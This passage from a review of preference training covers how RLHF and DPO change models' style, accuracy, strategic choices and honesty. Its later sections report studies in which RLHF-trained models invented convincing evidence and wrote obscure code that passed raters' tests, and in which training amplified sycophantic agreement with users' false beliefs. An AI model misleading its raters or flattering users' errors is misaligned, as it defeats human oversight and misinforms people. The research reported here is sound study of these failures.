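The most direct evidence points the other way. In a test by the same researchers, Tülu 3 8B wrote papers at three stages of its training and used "rather than" no more often at the end than after supervised fine-tuning. Raters seem to prefer some of these contrasts, and reward models seem to score them higher, but nobody has yet shown that preference training makes a model use them more often.

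### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

Preference training can in principle exaggerate a very small difference in style. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on pairs of answers that differed in their number of bold section headings.

| Training | Average number of bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
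| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO on pairs with 3 headings each | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between them until nearly every word was a heading. No answer in the training data had anywhere near 81 headings. Real preference data contain many differences at once, which should make such an extreme result less likely, but the experiment shows how a mild preference for formatting could produce a heavily formatted chatbot.

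*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) examines what preference training relies on inside a model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as dashes or legal terminology. The researchers froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and trained a small add-on that could only turn these features up or down. They trained it on AI-judged comparisons using SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

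They then switched off the add-on's control over one group of features at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted the preference data. In the smaller model, switching off control of the style features undid 58% of the improvement from training, while doing the same for the honesty, safety and ethics features undid about 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%.

Judging by these numbers, style is an easy way to satisfy preference data, but most of the larger model's improvement did not depend on it. The add-on also badly damaged both models. The larger one's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 76% to zero, while a copy with all its parameters trained by SimPO scored 78%. Ferrao and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic tool, and it may exaggerate how much ordinary preference training relies on style.

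### Gains that style cannot explain

If preference training changed only style, it should barely improve accuracy on tasks where a program checks the answers. The main experiments by Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers from weak models. Every preferred answer came from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and no person or AI judged the answers individually. The model being trained, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, performed about as well as the 3B model on average.

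DPO on these pairs raised the model's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with preference data that relied on much stronger models. Its score rose from 76.0 to 83.4 on GSM8K and from 31.2 to 42.6 on a harder set of maths problems. About a third of the average gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark where style matters a lot. Most of the rest came from mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions. One of the two coding scores fell slightly.

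The model could not have made these gains by copying. In a related test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a public preference dataset after removing all answers from models that were about as strong as the 3B Llama model or stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. This is another reason to be careful with LIMA, since a result about imitating answers may not hold for learning from the difference between them.

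The researchers explain the effect with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the right way to classify data is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier's accuracy depends on how closely its direction matches. A perfect match scores 1 and no relation scores 0. A student scores 0.8, and its two teachers score 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating either teacher would tend to lower the student's score. But subtracting the worse teacher's direction from the better one's gives a new direction with a component of 0.2 pointing the right way, and the student can improve by moving along it. With many dimensions, the teachers' mistakes are mostly unrelated to the student's, so they rarely make the student's mistakes worse as long as training stops in time.

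Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure directly how much of what alignment changes is superficial. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal summary of the text so far, h, by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score. They froze everything that computes h in the pretrained Llama 2 and trained only a correction ΔW, so that (W + ΔW)h would match the predictions of Llama 2 Chat as closely as possible. They counted whatever this correction could reproduce as superficial.

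| Test | Pretrained model | With corrected last layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School maths, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

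They calculated that the correction recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's gain in maths, 78% of its gain in truthfulness, and all of its gain in safety. One maths problem was to find the total cost of some pastries. The pretrained model just added up the three prices per dozen. With the correction, it worked in steps, as the chat model did, and got each subtotal right, but it added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694.

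The 58% does not measure style in the sense used here, because setting out the steps changed the final answer on many problems. The correction also completely reproduced the refusal of harmful requests, which is a decision rather than a matter of style. A change can therefore be shallow in the network and still alter what the model does. Llama 2 Chat was also trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and Chen and colleagues did not separate their effects.

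In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models that had then gone through RLHF using PPO. All were built on LLaMA 7B, and GPT-4 judged their outputs. The RLHF model wrote better summaries of Reddit posts, the kind of text both models had trained on, and of news articles, which neither had trained on. In a separate test on multi-step instructions unlike the training prompts, the RLHF model's performance dropped less than the fine-tuned model's.

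Some of this advantage could be presentation, since a judge such as GPT-4 may reward style. But a model that skips a step leaves out content, however well it writes. In a third condition, the fine-tuned model wrote 16 answers and the reward model picked the best. This beat RLHF on summaries, which suggests that the fine-tuned model could already write summaries that good, but not reliably. RLHF did better on instructions.

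RLHF also made the answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and found that the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A measure of how often the summaries contradicted one another showed no clear difference. The RLHF model's writing was also slightly more uniform across different posts.

The formula for the best policy predicts some loss of variety, since training shifts probability towards the highest-scoring answers. It also implies that a larger KL coefficient, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, should preserve more variety. In the experiment, however, a larger coefficient reduced variety further. The researchers don't explain this result, which shows that real training can depart from the formula.

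### Making an ability easier to reach

The disagreement over the superficial alignment hypothesis is partly about words. LIMA's supporters point out how little training a model needs to become useful, and its critics point out how much more it can still learn. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put both observations on one scale. They ask how much information someone must add to a model for it to reach a given score:

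complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program might contain a prompt, some training examples, or new parameters to add to the model, all of which count towards its length. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones, and the lengths they report are upper limits. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

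For some tasks the program is short. The pretrained models in the study solved between 3% and 30% of GSM8K problems with a minimal prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of text, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. So a little information can bring most of the gain, as LIMA's supporters would expect, but the last few points take far more, as Raghavendra and colleagues found.

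By the same measure, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. The pretrained model could already solve many of the problems, but only when given a lot of information, most of which post-training built into the model.

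As with the toy chatbot and its calf patients, users would notice a large change even when the model had gained no new capability, so calling the change "superficial" is misleading.

However, post-training did more than improve access. The best maths score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from another model, SmolLM3, rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training. This may be partly because the post-training data for both models included practice problems for the same benchmark. The study also measures only the combined effect of post-training, so it doesn't show how much came from preference training and how much from supervised fine-tuning or verifiable rewards.

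The researchers object to the last-layer test that Chen and colleagues used. On Olmo 3 7B, it produced longer programs and lower scores than the researchers' other methods. They also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only when changing the last layer can bring it out. Their objection seems right, and it is another reason not to read the 58% as the superficial share of alignment.

### What style is worth

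Lambert thinks the phrase "just style" has held back understanding of RLHF because it makes the changes sound unimportant. Style is part of what people value in information, and a good retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models did very well on Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, and Lambert thinks this was because they were more succinct and more fun than their rivals. On this argument, making a model more enjoyable to use is a real improvement, regardless of its benchmark scores.

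The argument that style matters is sound. A worried patient may understand a clearly organised answer and give up on a rambling one with the same advice. But the argument would hold even if preference training changed only style, so it doesn't show how much else the training changes. It also doesn't imply that every stylistic change is an improvement, since raters can favour length or formatting that doesn't help the reader.

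Improving a model's style can also make its answers less accurate. Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, who found that DPO improved the models' results with human judges but lowered their benchmark scores. The developers of Olmo 3 later trained their model extensively on chat, then passed over the versions with the highest chat scores and released one that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning.

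## Does preference training change the decisions a language model makes?

Preference training can change a language model's decisions, but in the models that researchers have tested stage by stage, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change. Many studies find that a pretrained model and the finished chatbot respond differently in games, gambles or moral dilemmas. Few of these studies can show which stage of training caused the difference.

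### What a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether preference training has made its chatbot more willing to accept poor offers in a negotiation. It needs to compare the model from just before the preference stage with the same model from just after. Comparing the chatbot with a competitor's would be of little help, because the two models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else.

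The model should also have to choose between fixed answers, such as "accept" and "reject", so that the researcher can measure the probability it gives to each word. When a model writes freely, a change of style can look like a change of strategy, as when a polite refusal is mistaken for partial acceptance. But a model may favour the word "no", or whichever option comes first, regardless of the question, so each question has to appear in several versions that swap the labels and the order.

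The company also has to measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning separately. Suppose the pretrained model accepts 30% of poor offers, the fine-tuned model 55%, and the finished chatbot 60%. Preference training accounts for only 5 points of the 30-point increase, but anyone who tested only the pretrained model and the chatbot might attribute the whole increase to it.

### Predicting what people do in games

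The largest comparison in strategic games meets some of these requirements. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of models, each with a pretrained ("base") model and a finished ("aligned") version from the same developer. They measured how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games.

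| Game | What people decided | Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a split of a sum that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy a product after a message from the seller | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | Which of two moves to make | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
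| Total | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

For each decision, the model received the rules and the history of the game so far. The researchers checked how closely the probabilities it gave to the possible answers tracked what people did. They left out a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the allowed answers, or if neither model predicted people even moderately well. This removed about half of the 480 comparisons, but the base models also won without the filtering, by 380 to 100.

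The base models still won when both models in a pair received the same prompt format. In the original comparison, which they won by 9.7 to 1, the aligned models received a chat format, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins, and the base models received plain text. The base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format. The difference in format therefore explains part of the original margin but not why the base models won. Changing the instructions made little difference. Across ten versions of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, including one instructing the model to be selfish and one instructing it to predict a participant's decision, the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

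The result reversed when there was no history to take into account, so alignment had not just made the models worse at everything. The aligned models won by 57 to 14 in games that people played only once, and by 62 to 28 at predicting choices between lotteries, which involve no opponent. Within the bargaining game, they won by 61 to 32 on first-round decisions but lost by 82 to 4 on later ones.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts a model towards behaviour people endorse and away from some of what people do. After several rounds, people bluff, bear grudges and retaliate, and raters are unlikely to reward a chatbot for doing the same. The researchers link this to the loss of variety after RLHF.

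This explanation is plausible, but the study measured how close the models' predictions were to a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone), not what raters endorse. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. But the equilibrium is often selfish. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player betrays the other, which few raters would call fair. A shift towards textbook answers would explain the results at least as well as a shift towards behaviour that raters approve of.

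The study is weak evidence about RLHF and strategy for two more reasons. First, it tested the models' predictions rather than their play. Its main measure, correlation, doesn't change if a model accepts every offer more readily by the same amount, so the results don't show whether aligned models accept more offers or fewer. Second, "aligned" usually meant supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, and the study did not test the model between the two stages, so it can't separate their effects.

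*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found a similar loss across a wider range of behaviour. Its dataset covers about 208,000 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions in nearly every comparison. The gap was smallest in economic games and largest in language tasks, so the effect is not specific to strategy. Reasoning training worsened predictions more than instruction tuning did, which is another sign that human preferences are not the only cause.

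### Cooperation in actual play

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 finished models from seven developers play 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The models behaved similarly to one another in games of competition and coordination. For instance, all scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness.

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Affonso uses as an illustration, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions of the game.

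Part of that range may reflect differences in the opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. The choice of opponent affects Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate because it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and only 4.5% of the time after a defection. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. These conditional rates are better evidence of different strategies than the overall figures because they compare the models' responses to the same move.

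The models diverged further in the last round. The prompt stated the number of rounds, so every model could work out that nobody could punish a defection in round ten. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time.

Cooperation also changed between generations. It fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso attributes the shared competitive skill to similar pretraining data and the differences in cooperation to each developer's alignment methods, mainly RLHF and Anthropic's use of written principles. But the study did not include pretrained versions of these models, and successive generations differ in far more than preference training. Affonso acknowledges that observational data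 cannot identify the cause.

### The omission bias and its source

In support of this view, Affonso cites a result on omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would do more good. Affonso reports a bias of 45 percentage points in language models and 5 in people, and describes the result as evidence that RLHF amplifies biases relative to base models.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 people and four chatbots responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and to 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The chatbots recommended inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, and were more altruistic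 in the group problems.

In the second experiment, which reworded the dilemmas, most of the models also favoured the word "no". A chatbot that answers "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" has advised silence the first time and reporting the second. People's answers were much more stable. Both biases appeared again in a third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

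Only the fourth experiment tested the effect of training. It compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, and the other two did not. This is good evidence that something in the chatbot's training produced the biases, at least in Llama. But that training included both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the experiment can't separate their effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), attributes the biases more broadly to "fine-tuning models for chatbot applications". The figures of 45 and 5 points compare models with people, so they don't measure what RLHF added.

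Later work supports the existence of the bias more than this explanation of its origin. *OMIT the Action* (2026) counted a preference for inaction only if it persisted when the question was reframed, and found one in all eight models tested, though its size varied widely. Prompting the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced it. Looking at cognitive biases more broadly, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) concluded in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that they come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them.

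### Testing the model after each stage

Some developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training, so researchers can test supervised fine-tuning and the later stages separately. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven families of open models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. Copies of the same checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in games that set individual gain against the good of the group.

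The table gives the share of cooperative choices in five of the games when the models could see the last 40 rounds. Each figure is an average over four payoff settings.

| Game | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Take less from a common resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Pay to benefit the other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
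| Volunteer for a task that needs one person | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Across these five games, cooperation fell by an average of about 27 percentage points during supervised fine-tuning and by another 3 or 4 points in the last stage. The models' response to history also changed mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Showing the models 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the pretrained models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the last stage.

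The fall in cooperation fits poorly with the idea that alignment makes models behave in ways people approve of, but it may partly reflect a gain in competence. When the payoff from donating shrank from well above its cost to barely above it, the pretrained models still donated between 53% and 54% of the time, which is close to chance. In the shared-pool game, lowering the return on contributions reduced the pretrained models' cooperation by about 3 points and the fine-tuned models' by about 10. Supervised fine-tuning may have taught the models to take the rules of a game into account, and most of these games reward selfishness in any single round.

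The last stage differed between model families. Some models went through DPO and others through RLHF, while DeepSeekMath's last stage was reinforcement learning for mathematics. Not every DPO model learned from human judgements; OLMo 3, for example, did not. The average for the last stage therefore measures more than preference training, and it can't show how much human raters contributed.

Choices about risk also seem to change little during DPO. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked checkpoints of OLMo 3 to choose between gambles, such as an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. They fitted a standard model of risky choice to the answers. One of its parameters describes attitude to risk, where 1 is neutral and lower values are more cautious. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, it was 0.88 after supervised fine-tuning and the same after DPO and the final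 reinforcement learning. The version trained for step-by-step reasoning behaved quite differently from the chat model, but the difference was already there after supervised fine-tuning.

Ge and colleagues report no systematic effect of DPO, but their figures include a possible exception. When prompts listed past payoffs instead of stating the odds, the smaller reasoning model's score for decisiveness over gains rose after DPO from 22 to 1,000, the highest value the fit allowed. The larger reasoning model also became more decisive. The study used only three basic gambles, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these changes.

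The pattern extends to judgements that involve no strategy. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The models contained information that separated the two kinds of text well, but they did not use it in their answers, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, this change happened during supervised fine-tuning.

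None of these studies isolates the effect of human raters' preferences on a model's choices. *Coopshift* comes closest, because it tests actual play before and after the last stage. Isolating the effect would require keeping the fine-tuned model and the training method fixed and varying only what the raters preferred.

### When the preferences are about the decision

Preference training may be able to change decisions even if its effect in released models is small, because the data used to train those models may contain little about decisions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

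Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions quickly. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a small Llama model gave neutral answers on immigration 38 percentage points more often. Preference training on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, generally did less. DPO changed no position by more than 13 points on the three topics for which the researchers give figures. They call the effects of preference training minimal, but that description does not fit SimPO, which raised support on climate change by 27 points.

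The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets often take nearly the same position, so they provide little signal for changing a model's position. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers clearly differed in values, preference training could shift the model's position, and how far depended on the algorithm. The study measured opinions in free text, so it doesn't show that the models would act differently. But the same reasoning should apply to decisions. If both answers in the calf example diagnose a strain, preferring one provides little signal for changing the model's diagnosis.

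*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) tested the effect on decisions directly by training models towards chosen attitudes to risk. One target was logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of a payoff adds the same value. A person with this attitude would take a certain $400 over an even chance of $1,000 or $100, even though the gamble pays $550 on average. Both supervised fine-tuning and DPO taught models to choose as the utility formula prescribes, and DPO was generally more accurate on new problems. So preference training can change a model's strategy when the preferred and rejected answers differ specifically in strategy, though the preferences here came from formulas, which are far more consistent than people.

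Supervised fine-tuning can do something similar without preference data. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one version of GPT-4o on the choices of a player who maximises their own payoff, and another on the choices of a player who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They calculated the right choices from explicit formulas, without using raters' judgments.

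The training carried over to a market simulation in which two sellers repeatedly set prices. The original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price under a prompt that hinted at collusion and much less under one that stressed competition. The self-interested version changed its prices less between the two prompts, and the moral version changed them least. Under the competitive prompt, the self-interested version charged the Nash equilibrium price and the moral version charged well below it. Fine-tuning therefore made each model's strategy more stable across prompts, but it was supervised training on calculated answers, so the results don't show whether training on human ratings could have done the same.

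## Does preference training reward being right or convincing the raters?

Preference training rewards whatever convinces the raters, so it rewards being right only when they can tell right answers from wrong ones. In an early case at OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For the main version of the model, hired raters picked the best of four summaries 60,000 times.

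The raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. A simple program that copied the first three sentences did slightly better with the raters than the model did.

Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. For the model trained on human preferences, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries stated only what the source supported. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, and the errors were often swapped names. The researchers instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. The pretrained model already copied some of the time,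 which produced accurate summaries, and training made it copy more.

Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for raters preferring copied sentences to human-written summaries. They pointed out that copying is very easy to check for. A rater who finds the sentence in the article can approve it without asking whether it covers what matters. The researchers did not notice during training that raters might be working this way. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledges that the raters' preferences did not always match the company's own.

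The starting point also mattered, as it did for the game-playing agents. When preference training began from the model already trained to imitate human summaries, the final model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news.

### Correctness, judgement and proxy

Raters scored the summariser highly, but it didn't do what its designers wanted, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) define them as follows in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The calf question is an illustration added here.

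| Reward | What it measures | In the calf question |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | Whether the output is right, as experts with unlimited time would judge it | Whether seeing a doctor today was the right advice |
| Rater's judgement | Whether the output seems right to a person with limited time | Which answer a rater prefers after a few minutes |
| Trained proxy | The score that training optimises | The number the reward model gives the answer |

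Preference training rewards answers that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are correct. If the reward model gives high scores to repetitive nonsense, raters can spot the fault and correct it with new comparisons. But when the raters themselves prefer a well-argued wrong answer, more comparisons from them will reinforce the mistake, and they will judge the resulting model to be better. Researchers need tasks with known answers to detect this problem.

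### An experiment with timed raters

Wen and colleagues used two such tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

The raters for the reading task were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The raters for the programming task were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A correct decision earned a rater $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task, and up to $9 on the programming task. Raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

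The researchers tried three rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Arena, the website where people compare chatbots. The programming task had too little human data to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

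RLHF raised raters' approval in all three settings but barely changed correctness. The table also shows false approvals, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Setting | Rise in approval | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
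| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these settings, raters' decisions after RLHF were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task before and after RLHF, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests.

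The raters' comments suggest that after RLHF, the reading model's arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. Before RLHF, it had often begun by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. In one case after RLHF, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, yet they often passed all the tests a rater wrote. One such program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests for its problem, while the earlier model's program, whose flaws were easier to spot, had passed 58%.

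As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled raters far less often. They concluded that flaws in the proxy reward had led the original models, trained with a standard RLHF pipeline, to learn to exploit human weaknesses.

### The experiment re-examined

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that the pipeline was standard. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the reading task with the original code and the Arena reward, their model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published model from before RLHF chose B 88.5% of the time. They looked for the cause and found two serious problems.

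First, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, when the average passage had about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that they did not in 86–88% of examples. The model being trained therefore had to guess most of the time.

The other problem was that the reward model had no access to the passage. It scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. When a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't identify it either, the model can increase its reward mainly by sounding convincing.

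Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept the newer model and prompts but again withheld the full passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the passage mattered. But the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the proxy rises while accuracy falls, did not return. The choice of model or prompts must therefore have played some part in it, although they say the missing information was entirely responsible. The arguments may still have become more persuasive while accuracy stayed flat. Only human raters could have settled that, and they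 did not repeat the human study.

They did not rerun the other two settings either. The reward model trained on judgements of arguments had the same blind spot, so they see no reason to trust that result more. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. In the version of the re-examination posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

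In a reply printed in the same post, the original team says the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They meant the study as a "model organism", a system given a known weakness so that researchers can study the consequences. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and they point out that popular training software often shortens inputs. They still consider the deception unintended, because they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving.

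The reply is fair about intentions, but it concedes much of what made the paper important. Readers took the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF, and the paper did not mention that the reward model lacked the passage. The human raters did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The programming result holds up best, but its reward was a rule about two easy tests, not a model of anyone's preferences.

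This leaves a narrower finding, that optimisation can produce arguments that fool people when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth. That is unusual for a story that anyone can read, but a rater judging a specialist's argument may be about as unable to check it as the reward model that was not given the passage.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how much this experiment shows about the size of the effect when paid raters provide the feedback.

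### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is better documented. Suppose the person with the sore calf writes, "It's only a strain, isn't it?" A chatbot can agree or explain why it might be a clot, in the same friendly tone either way. If training makes a model endorse false beliefs more often, it has changed the model's strategy.

Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to one that corrected it. When they optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, the answers repeated users' errors more often and increasingly gave work more praise when the user liked it. Other kinds of sycophancy did not consistently increase.

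Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training should have this effect. They start from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/λ). Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Then

change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

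where m_agree is the average of exp(r/λ) over the agreeing answers, m_correct is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct.

Suppose the reference model agrees with the calf patient 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one. Training raises that rate to 41% at λ = 1 and to 76% at λ = 0.25. If the model agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 1.6% and 7%. The factor p(1 − p) is small when a model nearly always gives the same answer, so training adds little sycophancy to a model that almost always corrects the patient.

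Because the averages are of exp(r/λ) rather than r, a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than the typical one. Suppose all the correcting answers score 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −1 and the tenth scores 3, so agreeing answers score lower on average. Light training, at λ = 10, lowers the rate of agreement slightly, from 30% to 29%. Stronger training, at λ = 1, raises it to 50%, because it makes the agreeing answers that score 3 much more likely. A developer who tested for sycophancy early in training could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

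Itai Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices correctly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Log-odds give strong preferences extra weight. For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs, and 99% prefer the correction in a tenth. The nine mild preferences add up to 3.6 and the strong one counts for −4.6, so the reward model scores correction higher on average, even though most raters preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

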